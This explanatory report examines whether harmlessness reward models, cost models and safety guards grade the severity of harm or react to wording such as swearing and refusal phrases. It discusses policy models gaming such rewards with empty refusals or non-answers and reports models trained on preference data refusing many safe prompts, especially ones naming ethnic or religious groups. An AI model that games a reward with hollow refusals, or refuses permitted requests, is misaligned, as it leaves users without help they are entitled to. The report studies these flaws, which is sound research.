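# Do harmlessness reward models grade the severity of harm or react to surface cues?

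## What harmlessness reward models are and what grading severity would mean

A harmlessness reward model is a program that reads a request and a response and returns one number, which is higher for less harmful responses. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system picks the less harmful of two responses to the same request. They then use its scores to train a separate language model, the one the public talks to, to avoid harmful answers.

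A comparison records which response was worse but usually not how much worse, so what the reward model's score measures is an open question. The score may fall in proportion to the damage a response could do, or it may fall because the response contains a swear word and rise because it contains an apology and a refusal. Such wording counts here as a surface cue because it often accompanies harmful or harmless text but can change while the harm stays the same. Whether the score tracks severity or surface cues matters when someone weighs it against something else, such as how useful an answer is.

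### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, carried it out. Paid online workers chatted with a language model and saw two possible responses at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. Each judgment gives a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label recording the worker's choice. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was. The team discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

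The team trained the reward model on these pairs. The model is a language model that outputs a score instead of text. Training adjusts it so that the response raters judged better tends to get the higher score, using a loss that depends on the difference between the two scores.

The policy model then learns from the scores. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely, with a small penalty for drifting far from the starting point. Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward. They wrote that there was "no good reason" for this beyond precedent and simplicity, and suspected that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs.

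The policy model will produce more of whatever raises the score. In the Anthropic work, a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and some early policy models told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy.

An AI system can replace the raters. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a language model reads two responses to a harmful prompt and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better under a written principle. The rest of the procedure is the same.

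### Four kinds of system

Researchers have looked for sensitivity to severity and to surface cues in four kinds of system, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

This report is mainly about reward models trained on preference pairs. Many of the public ones are general-purpose. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that the preference data often mix helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so a low score may mean only that a response is useless.

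A cost model is a harmlessness model with the sign reversed, so its score rises with harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a cost model on preference pairs and on labels marking each response as harmful or harmless, so that harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below. They then trained the policy model for helpfulness while keeping its average cost under a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, the size of each cost matters as well as its sign. For example, with the limit at zero, one response with a cost of 4 balances four responses with a cost of −1 each.

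Developers train safety guards on labelled examples rather than preference pairs, to mark a prompt or a response as harmful or not, and mostly use them as filters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical guard, trained on more than 1.19 million samples, that gives separate verdicts on the prompt, on the response, and on whether the response is a refusal. The report calls its three categories, safe, controversial and unsafe, severity levels, but "controversial" means that the verdict depends on context or on whom one asks. The Qwen team found such cases by training two versions of the guard on different balances of safe and unsafe examples and collecting the items on which they disagreed. A petty offence that everyone condemns would therefore get the same "unsafe" label as the gravest ones.

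An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions for rating a response. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had judges score responses on dozens of separate criteria and used a weighted sum of the scores as a training reward. They object that preference data combines many considerations into one judgment and so hides what drives the reward. With written instructions, developers can at least tell a judge what wording to ignore. For example, under the instructions for their helpfulness grader, a well-written refusal still earns zero.

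Developers mix reward models, guard models and LLM judges. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for harmless prompts that averages the scores of a preference-trained reward model and an LLM judge, and the Qwen team used its guard model as a feedback signal in training. When a guard or judge is used in the reward, its flaws become flaws in the reward. Otherwise, evidence about guards and judges applies to reward models only by analogy.

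### What severity is, and where to look for it

Severity is how bad a harm is, based on factors such as the damage, the number of people affected, the likelihood and whether the harm is reversible. Published scales treat these factors differently. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) separates intensity, reach and plausibility. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses medical harm classes that give more weight to permanent loss of function. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts more than a million deaths in its top level.

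A request has a severity and so does the response to it, and the two can come far apart. The 100 people who rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for *PluriHarms* (2026) were rating requests. A reward model scores responses. The scoring rule in *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, shows how the two fit together:

harm of the response = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the hazard of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the response is a substantive refusal and 1 if it isn't. E and N, each from 1 to 4, rate how executable the response is and how much new risk it adds. The vaguest possible answer to a question of hazard 5 scores 5 × 2/8, or 1.25, while a full working answer to a question of hazard 2 scores 2. The answer to the milder question does more harm, so a system that graded only the question would rank the two responses in the wrong order.

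Trained models do make this mistake. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example from o3, a model that their employer OpenAI had trained to refuse requests with harmful intent. Two requests asked for the same technical figures on setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model supplied them when the request sounded like an engineering exercise and refused when it sounded more sinister. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) measured something similar in a safety guard. They paired each prompt with one safe and one unsafe response, so the guard had to judge the response to get both right. After a first round of training on conventional data, it got 13.9% of these pairs right. Nearly every unsafe response in that data was unsafe from its first word, and the guard could do well in training by judging the prompt alone. A preference-trained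 reward model has an advantage in this one respect, because both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt and judging the prompt alone would never tell them apart.

We need to separate two standards for a severity score. Here, h is the harm a response does and s is its reward score.

- **Ordinal severity calibration:** worse harms always get worse scores. If h(a) is greater than h(b), then s(a) is lower than s(b).
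- **Proportional severity calibration:** differences between scores match differences in harm. For some fixed positive number k, s(b) − s(a) = k × (h(a) − h(b)).

Suppose three responses do 1, 2 and 10 units of harm. Scores of −1, −2 and −3 meet the ordinal standard but badly fail the proportional one, which would need something like −1, −2 and −10. The proportional standard is also harder to check, because it requires a harm scale on which twice the value means twice the harm. Many scales don't have this property. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) rates "stop your insulin" 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse 1, but its scale is only ordinal, so the ratings don't show that the insulin advice is five times as bad. For the same reason, the paper takes the highest severity present instead of adding severities up.

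"Calibration" is also used in this literature to mean that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one response to the other. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested the reward models for their human-feedback assistant this way. In a calibrated model, raters should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when the gap is one point, and about 95% of the time when it is three. A model can pass this test perfectly and still be useless as a gauge of severity. If 95% of raters think a sentence is worse with a swear word in it, and 95% think instructions for arson are worse than instructions for shoplifting, both gaps should be about three points, even though the difference in harm is much larger in the second pair.

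### Three hypotheses about the score

Under the severity hypothesis, a reward model's score falls as the harm gets worse. Engineers can build such a reward deliberately. In the OpenAI work, Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score that is 1 for full compliance with policy, intermediate for minor violations, and 0 for severe ones. This doesn't show that a model would learn such a scale from preference pairs.

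Under the line hypothesis, the score reflects only whether a response crossed some line. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes a cost model of roughly this sort. Its training labels are 0 for safe and 1 for anything that could assist malicious use, and it outputs a number between the two. If one response scores 0.98 and another 0.7, the model is more confident that the first is unsafe, but the first is not necessarily more harmful.

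Under the cue hypothesis, the score depends on wording. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a hand-written reward that nearly fits this description. When a label marks the sample as risky, any response that contains a refusal pattern earns +3.0 and any other response earns −3.0, regardless of how much harm it would do. Trained models can behave somewhat like this too. According to Pandit and colleagues, the cost model from *Safe RLHF* rated as unsafe a reply that merely told a novelist that one can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues were arguing for a replacement, so their example shows that the error happens but not how often. Christian and colleagues asked ten general-purpose reward models to score every possible one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. One small model gave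 "massacres" and a common obscenity the same score, −9.312, and gave "pathologist" −9.250. These scores are close even though massacres are far more harmful than pathologists, perhaps partly because all three words are bad answers to the question.

### A test that separates them

To tell the hypotheses apart, we need responses in which harm and wording vary independently. For example, a user might ask what to say to an elderly neighbour who keeps bringing up her savings. One reply offers a harmless joke about banks, and another offers a working script for getting her to transfer the savings to the user. Each reply has a polite version and a crude one, which adds swearing only in asides to the user so that the joke and the script stay the same. Each version appears with and without an opening sentence such as "I can't help with that", after which the reply helps anyway, giving eight cells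 in total. In the table, a higher score means less harmful, as it does for a reward model; for a cost model, the directions reverse.

| Reply | Severity hypothesis | Line hypothesis | Cue hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke, polite, no refusal phrase | High | Pass | High |
| Joke, polite, refusal phrase | High | Pass | Highest |
| Joke, crude, no refusal phrase | High, perhaps a shade lower | Pass | Lowest |
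| Joke, crude, refusal phrase | High, perhaps a shade lower | Pass | Middling |
| Fraud script, polite, no refusal phrase | Very low | Fail | High |
| Fraud script, polite, refusal phrase | Very low | Fail | Highest |
| Fraud script, crude, no refusal phrase | Very low | Fail | Lowest |
| Fraud script, crude, refusal phrase | Very low | Fail | Middling |

"Pass" and "fail" stand for one common high score and one common low score. "Shade lower" appears because swearing can itself be slightly offensive, and a good measure of severity may deduct a little for it. Under the cue hypothesis, the bottom four rows repeat the scores of the top four, and polite help with robbing a pensioner scores higher than a rude joke.

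The severity and line columns, though, predict the same order. To distinguish them, the test needs a second harm that crosses the line, such as a script for borrowing ten pounds from the neighbour without intending to repay it. If the score tracks severity, this petty swindle should score much closer to the joke than the theft of her savings does. If the score reflects only whether a request crosses the line, both swindles should score alike.

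A genuine refusal removes the harm by withholding the script, but the refusal phrase in the grid leaves every later word in place. Lenin and colleagues label a response unsafe if it opens with a refusal and then gives the procedure, and the same label is right here. A pointless refusal before a joke also makes the answer worse, so a general-purpose reward model might give it a lower score for that reason. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) used a sensible control when testing safety guards in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. They held the harmful text fixed and compared the effect of adding a refusal sentence with the effect of adding an unrelated one.

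Using the same request throughout the grid keeps its topic words constant. Testing whether the reward model reacts to topic keywords requires one more reply, such as an explanation of how savings frauds work that helps the neighbour spot them. That reply would contain many fraud-related words but be harmless.

A real model may well mix all three. As a first approximation its score might be

s = −a × severity − b × (1 if over the line) − c × (1 if crude) + d × (1 if there is a refusal phrase)

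and the grid, with the petty swindle added, gives a way to estimate each weight. Simple addition is an assumption, since a refusal phrase might have an effect only next to grave content, but comparing the phrase's effect across the rows would reveal that.

Scores that mix severity with surface cues are easy to misread. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward model deducts 10 points for the theft of the savings, 1 for the petty swindle and 3 for swearing. The crude joke then scores −3 and the polite reply involving the theft scores −10, so a test with only those two replies would not reveal a problem. But the joke also scores below the polite reply involving the petty swindle, at −1, although the swindle is more harmful. Surface cues reverse the order wherever the difference in severity is worth fewer points than the cue, so a test that compares only harmless replies with atrocious ones will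 tend to miss these errors.

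## What the training objective can teach about severity

Most reward models are trained on preference pairs using the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. The formula has no term for how harmful a response is, so severity can affect the scores only indirectly, through raters' choices and the underlying language model's earlier training.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

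For a prompt x, call the response the rater chose y₁ and the one the rater rejected y₂. The reward model gives each a score, s(x, y₁) and s(x, y₂). The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between them into a probability that a rater would choose y₁:

P(y₁ chosen) = σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ converts any gap into a number between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero gives 50%. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

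loss = −ln σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂))

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points, and 3.05 when it trails by three. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the gap (the chosen score minus the rejected score) has magnitude 1 − σ(gap). This is 0.5 at a gap of zero and 0.05 at three, so pairs in which the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one have little effect on further training.

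### The missing constant for each prompt

Only the difference between two scores appears in the loss, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Suppose we add a constant c(x) to every score under prompt x. Then

[s(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [s(x, y₂) + c(x)] = s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)

and the loss stays the same, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise*. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

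If a user asks how long to boil an egg, a reward model might give 0 to a polite answer and −2 to the same answer with an insult. If another user asks how to clean a bathroom, it might give 0 to safe advice and −6 to courteous advice to mix two cleaners that give off a toxic gas. Adding 7 to both bathroom scores would raise the dangerous advice to 1, above either answer about the egg. The loss wouldn't change, because it depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt. Comparisons within prompts therefore don't determine how a mild harm under one prompt scores relative to a grave harm under another.

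Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that such constants never change which policy model has the highest average reward. The policy model chooses responses, not prompts, so it can't raise its reward by switching from the egg prompt to the bathroom prompt. The constants therefore matter less in ordinary training than when someone compares scores between prompts, for example by filtering a dataset with one cut-off or by reading the score as a measure of harm.

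The constants in real reward models aren't arbitrary, because a network trained on many prompts applies what it learns from one prompt to others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models, three of them trained only on pairs, by pooling responses to many prompts and keeping the top-scoring 30%. When they subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score, the selected responses became less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The constants evidently held useful information, even though the loss doesn't require them to. These tests measured helpfulness, though, and the constants may be less informative about harm.

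A common addition to the loss can make matters worse. Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of each score to stabilise training. If the rest of the loss uses only comparisons, the constant that minimises this penalty centres each prompt's scores on zero. Two fraud scripts, one slightly less damaging than the other, would then get scores like +1 and −1, the same as the polite and rude answers about the egg.

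Developers could remove the ambiguity by asking raters to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this. Developers could also train on ratings of single responses, since a loss that compares each score with a rating changes when the constant changes.

### The gap follows agreement among raters

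Within one prompt the loss does favour a particular gap. If a share p of raters choose the first response, the average loss at gap g is

−p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g)

which is lowest where σ(g) = p, or equivalently g = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose 90% of raters reject the rude answer about the egg, which gives a fitted gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. Suppose also that only 70% notice what is wrong with the toxic cleaning advice, because it is polite and sounds competent. Its fitted gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, so the insult lowers a response's score 2.6 times as much as the poisonous gas does. If every rater rejected both answers, the best gap would be infinite for both, and only a penalty on large scores or stopping training would keep it finite. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection with an obvious spelling error and dangerously wrong medical advice, both of which raters would reject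 nearly every time.

The score gap would measure the difference in harm if raters perceived that difference with a random error that followed the logistic curve and had the same spread for every pair. Agreement among raters would then rise with the difference in harm at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives the formula as a special case that needs specific assumptions about how quality varies. Equal spread looks implausible for harm, because anyone can see an insult, while spotting the gas takes some knowledge of chemistry. Still, grave harms are often easy to notice, so agreement may be a usable proxy for severity on average. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of models, the average scores of pair-trained reward models rose with people's ratings of responses on a seven-point scale, for both safety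 prompts and ordinary ones, but the raters were judging the quality of answers rather than the severity of harms.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked the link between score gaps and agreement directly in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They scored 512 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a trained reward model and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. In the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half, and its verdicts matched the original human labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the narrowest gaps, it did so for fewer than 40%, and its verdicts matched the labels less than half the time. Repeated answers from one judge are a poor substitute for a panel of people, but the pattern fits the formula's prediction.

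Lin and colleagues also note that most public datasets contain only one label per pair. They calculate that estimating a 70% share to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence would take 81 labels. A reward model never has that many labels for a single pair, so it has to pool evidence from similar pairs. What it learns about severity therefore depends heavily on whether those pairs are similar in harm or in wording.

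### The shortcut argument

In a hypothetical dataset, every pair contains a crude response and a polite one. The crude response is more harmful in 98% of pairs, and the polite one is more harmful in the other 2%. Raters pick the less harmful response 90% of the time, and their errors are random.

A model that scores only harm can reach an average loss of 0.325, the lowest possible given the raters' errors. A model that scores only crudeness agrees with the raters in 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 88.4% of pairs and can reach a loss of 0.359. Giving every response the same score results in a loss of 0.693, so the crudeness model achieves 91% of the possible improvement over that baseline. If the crude response were the more harmful one in every pair, the two models would have identical losses, and no amount of such data would favour the one that measures harm.

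The most direct way to make the training loss distinguish severity from crudeness is to include counterexamples, pairs in which the polite response is the more harmful one. If they make up 30% of pairs instead of 2%, the lowest loss the crudeness model can reach rises to 0.641, barely better than chance. Audits can measure how often cues and harm coincide in real preference data.

Model capacity matters too. A small network may be able to detect swearing but not work out that two cleaning products react. A larger one can represent both, but training may still not find the better solution. Once the score depends on crudeness, most pairs already have a wide score gap and little effect on training, so any further learning comes largely from the few counterexamples.

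Pretraining probably helps reward models grade severity. They start out as language models trained on a great deal of text about poisons, fraud and injury, so they may already represent harm in a way the score can use. For a related reason, the Llama 2 team started its reward models from chat-model checkpoints. They wanted the reward model to have the same knowledge as the chat model, and worried that a mismatch would lead it to favour made-up facts. But pretraining also makes reward models excellent at detecting swearing and apologies. The loss permits such shortcuts, and only tests on trained models can show how far the models rely on them.

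Raters may also dislike swearing itself and mark responses down for it. If so, even a reward model trained on unlimited data would penalize crudeness separately from harm, because ignoring crudeness would make its predictions of the raters' choices less accurate.

### The Safe RLHF cost model

The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained in 2023 was an early attempt to get more out of harmlessness data. For a pair in which workers judged response a more harmful than response b, the loss on their costs C(a) and C(b) is

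loss = −ln σ(C(a) − C(b)) − ln σ(z_a × C(a)) − ln σ(z_b × C(b))

where z is +1 for a response that workers labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with the more harmful response taking the higher score. The other two enforce the sign of each cost.

Dai and colleagues explain the zero point with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labelling a response harmful then means judging it worse than the imaginary one. The boundary is at zero for every prompt, so costs from different prompts share a reference point. Adding the same constant to the costs of both replies to a prompt now changes the loss. For example, adding 7 to the cost of both replies about the bathroom would put the safe one above zero and raise the loss.

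The label terms don't put different kinds of harm on a common scale of severity. Workers called a response harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from vulgar and offensive language to terrorism and child abuse. A rude answer and a plan for an attack can both be labelled +1, for harmful, and the formula pushes both costs upwards in the same way. With the label terms alone, the fitted cost depends on how many labels agree. If 90% of labels mark responses like the rude answer as harmful and 70% mark responses like the toxic advice, the costs are 2.20 and 0.85. The comparison term can correct the order of two responses to the same prompt, but these two answer different prompts.

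The comparisons add something that the labels lack. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier, their policy model's harmlessness improved much less. Results from *Llama 2* suggest that the labels teach a model little about degrees of harm. When the team added a similar safe-or-unsafe term to the loss of its safety reward model, the share of unsafe responses that scored below a fixed cut-off rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. But for pairs in which both responses were unsafe, accuracy at picking the one raters preferred barely changed, from 59.5% to 59.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 94.3% on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Two unsafe responses are often about equally bad, which makes them hard for people to rank too, but these are the pairs that could teach a model that some harms are worse than others.

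Later work nonetheless treats the size of the cost as meaningful. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) scores a response as its helpfulness reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is a weight adjusted during training. At any given λ, a response with twice the cost loses twice as many points. In the paper's tests, responses had an average cost of 10.63 from an ordinary fine-tuned model and −11.64 from a model trained with Safe RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 22 points means odds of several billion to one that a rater would call the higher-cost response more harmful. No panel of raters could supply evidence for such odds. Costs of that size come from the network's extrapolation, and the training loss does not tie them to the amount of damage.

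### Strength of preference as a margin

Raters can also say how much better one response is. For Llama 2, they marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). The team turned this answer into a margin m and subtracted it from the gap:

loss = −ln σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) − m)

They tried large margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four answers, and small ones a third of that size. *APLOT* (2025) shows that with a margin, the training pressure to widen the gap stays strong until the gap exceeds the margin, and then fades.

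This could repair the example of the egg and the bathroom. Suppose the 90% who reject the insult call the polite answer slightly better, the 70% who notice the gas call the safe advice significantly better, and the dissenters in both cases answer "negligibly better". Minimising the loss gives these gaps:

| Fault in the rejected response | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
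| Insult | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Toxic gas | 0.85 | 1.59 | 3.35 |

With small margins, the reward model still penalizes the insult far more than the gas. Large margins correct the order, but the model then penalizes the gas only slightly more than the insult. The result depends on margins that the developers picked by hand.

Margins improved accuracy only slightly. On the helpfulness reward model, the only one for which *Llama 2* gives this comparison, average accuracy was 62.5% without margins, 63.0% with small ones and 62.9% with large ones. Accuracy measures only which response scored higher, so it would miss any improvement in the spacing between scores. But the scores split into two clusters, and larger margins made the split sharper, which is nearly the opposite of a graded scale. Meta later dropped the margin, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its benefits diminished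 as the amount of data grew.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise hand-set margins as ad hoc, along with related methods that multiply the loss by the strength of preference or convert that strength into a probability. They instead learn cut-offs that divide the score gap into ranges, so that a gap in one range predicts "slightly better", a gap in the next range up predicts "better", and so on. On 448 held-out comparisons with seven possible answers, their model predicted the exact answer 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% within one level for the best of the older methods, with cut-offs fitted afterwards. This is real progress in predicting raters' answers, but "significantly better" is still the strongest answer available, whether the rejected response would cost someone a week's wages or kill a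 thousand people.

An open-ended scale requires asking annotators a different question. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking which of two preferences is stronger, even when they concern different prompts. An annotator could say that safe advice beats toxic advice by more than a polite answer beats a rude one. In training, the score gap for the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. This supplies the information missing from the egg and bathroom pairs, and with enough finely spaced comparisons, the order of the gaps would determine their relative sizes. The constant for each prompt would remain undetermined, because shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount changes no gap. Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea on general answer quality, with preference strengths derived from AI ratings.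 The version that ranked responses most accurately put the preference strengths in roughly the right order, but its score gaps distorted their sizes.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that no method based on binary choices can make up for the missing information. Two developers could agree on which response is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their comparison data would be identical, so any training method would choose the same policy model for both, and that model could be wrong for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and fitted the score gap to the amount. Money provides a proportional scale, since five dollars is five times one dollar. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 valuations in total and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model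 fitted to these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one fitted to choices, though part of that advantage may come from having learned the units.

The amounts measure how much an improvement is worth to the labeller, not how much harm it prevents. The paper's example of a high valuation is 6.34, for replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures. A labeller might well pay less to protect a stranger's savings.

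## What audits of the training data show

A reward model can use a surface cue as a proxy for harm only if the two are correlated in the training data, and auditors can count how often they occur together. These counts show which shortcuts a model could learn from the data but not which ones it did learn, because a model that grades harm and one that reacts to apologies may fit the same data almost equally well. The most detailed audit covers the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic in 2022.

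### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

The Anthropic team deliberately left harm undefined. They relied on the workers' intuitions about which reply was more harmful and hoped that variety would make up for the lack of rules. Workers tried, for instance, to get help planning a bank robbery or to draw the model into toxic language. One worker may have ranked replies by the damage they could do and another by how offensive they sounded, and the data don't record which criterion each worker used.

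At one stage, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic's team decided which workers to keep by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by checking their choices. When Anthropic researchers later judged about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The team called this agreement poor but suspected that the sample was harder than average. The sample also came from a test set that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

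The procedure also affected what kinds of reply entered the data, because each harmlessness conversation tended to continue from the more harmful reply and so got worse as it went on. Bai and colleagues concluded that models could learn from the data what not to do, but not how to give a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. They had hoped that models would explain the problem with such a request and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed "hostage negotiation".

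### What the preferred replies look like

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a large sample of the chosen replies, the ones that workers had not marked as more harmful. They used 400 conversations to settle on three categories, then labelled 4,200 chosen replies by hand, a random tenth of the harmlessness data:

- 11.8% were acceptable. The model refused for safety reasons, or explained what was harmful about the request and gave advice.
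- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer. It repeated the question, said it didn't understand, or printed stray symbols.
- 43.7% were still harmful, and counted as chosen only because the alternative was worse.

In one pair, a user posing as a detective wanted to frame a homeless man for murder. The chosen reply asked whether the detective had any homeless friends to pick from instead. The rejected one suggested accusing the man of a second killing.

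The authors labelled the conversations themselves, most of them only once. When they relabelled 400, the share in each category changed little, but agreement on individual replies was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The finding that 44.5% of chosen replies failed to answer is consistent with the severity hypothesis, since a perfect judge of harm would also prefer such a reply to a working plan for a robbery. But a reward model could fit these choices by rewarding expressions of confusion instead. How well that shortcut would work depends on how many rejected replies also failed to answer, and the audit labelled only the chosen ones. "I don't understand" would predict the workers' choices well if almost none of the rejected replies were failures, but would do little to predict them if 44.5% were.

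Chehbouni and colleagues call the 43.7% an "illusion of choice" because the workers could only pick the less bad of two bad answers. These comparisons may still be the most useful in the dataset for teaching severity. A model can learn to prefer a refusal to a bomb recipe just by learning to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, but choosing between two harmful replies requires some judgment of how harmful each one is. The workers may not have ranked such pairs correctly, however, and the Llama 2 safety reward model did only modestly better than chance on pairs in which both replies were unsafe.

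### Prompts from alphabet soup to violent crime

The prompts vary even more than the replies. Chehbouni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the prompts into ten groups, including theft, racist language, harmful pranks, drugs, violence, and one they called "irrelevant". One worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and another asked whether time only flows forward. Others asked about bestiality or how to drug someone at a bar.

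The dataset has no severity labels, although the later PKU-SafeRLHF dataset does. Every comparison counts equally in training, so a preference between two replies about soup has the same weight as one between two replies about drugging a stranger.

The vocabulary of the harmlessness data also differs sharply from that of the helpfulness data, which makes up about 73% of the whole. Slurs and words for crimes are typical of the harmlessness data, while "oregano" and "squash" are typical of the helpfulness data. Both replies in a comparison share the same prompt, so its words alone can't favour either one, but they can indicate which instruction the worker was following. After a question about oregano, the worker picked the more helpful reply, whereas after a slur, the worker marked the more harmful reply, and the other, recorded as chosen, was often a non-answer. A reward model could therefore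 learn to favour non-answers whenever the prompt contains a word typical of the harmlessness data, without estimating harm.

Some of those words name groups of people. Chehbouni and colleagues searched for 50 identity terms and found "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often in the harmlessness prompts, and "old", "young" and "American" more often in the helpfulness prompts.

### What models trained on the data refuse

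To test whether models learn this association, the team trained three older language models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, chosen because they had not already had extensive safety training. It trained each one on three versions of the data: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version that excluded samples whose prompts contained any of the 50 identity terms. The filter removed about 4% of the training samples.

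The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy model on preference pairs with a Bradley–Terry-style loss and no separate reward model. The results therefore show what policy models learned from the data and are only indirect evidence about reward models.

The first test was XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The team generated 25 replies to each prompt and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

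| Refusals of | Training data | GPT-2 | Pythia | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Safe prompts | Full | 33.7% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| Safe prompts | Filtered | 23.2% | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| Unsafe prompts | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Unsafe prompts | Full | 61.2% | 44.2% | 62.5% |
| Unsafe prompts | Filtered | 49.2% | 39.3% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but they also refused 16% to 34% of the safe ones. Filtering out the identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts in GPT-2 and OPT but not in Pythia. It also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, so part of the effect may be that the models became less cautious overall. In GPT-2, though, refusals of safe prompts fell by 31%, while refusals of unsafe ones fell by only 20%.

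In a second test, the team inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts about demographic groups. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the time with "African American" and 88% with "Hispanic", but 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". Every prompt was safe and only the group name changed, so differences in harm can't explain the gap. Refusal rates roughly tracked how the terms were distributed between the two parts of the dataset, and filtering lowered the rates for almost every term. This is good evidence that these models learned a shortcut available in the data.

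Many of the "refusals" were expressions of confusion. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset apologised and said it didn't understand the question, whereas the version trained on filtered data gave an answer about notice periods. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of outputs from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset and in 0.1% from the version trained on helpfulness alone. Chehbouni and colleagues plausibly attribute the apologies to the many chosen replies in which the model had failed to answer. But their models were first trained to imitate the chosen replies, a stage that reward models don't go through, so some of the apologies may come from copying.

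### Refusals in safety-guard data

Safety guards learn from labelled examples, so auditors can count how often refusals are labelled harmful. In 2026, Feng and colleagues did this for two widely used training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, looking only at replies to harmful prompts.

| Reply and its label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
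| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
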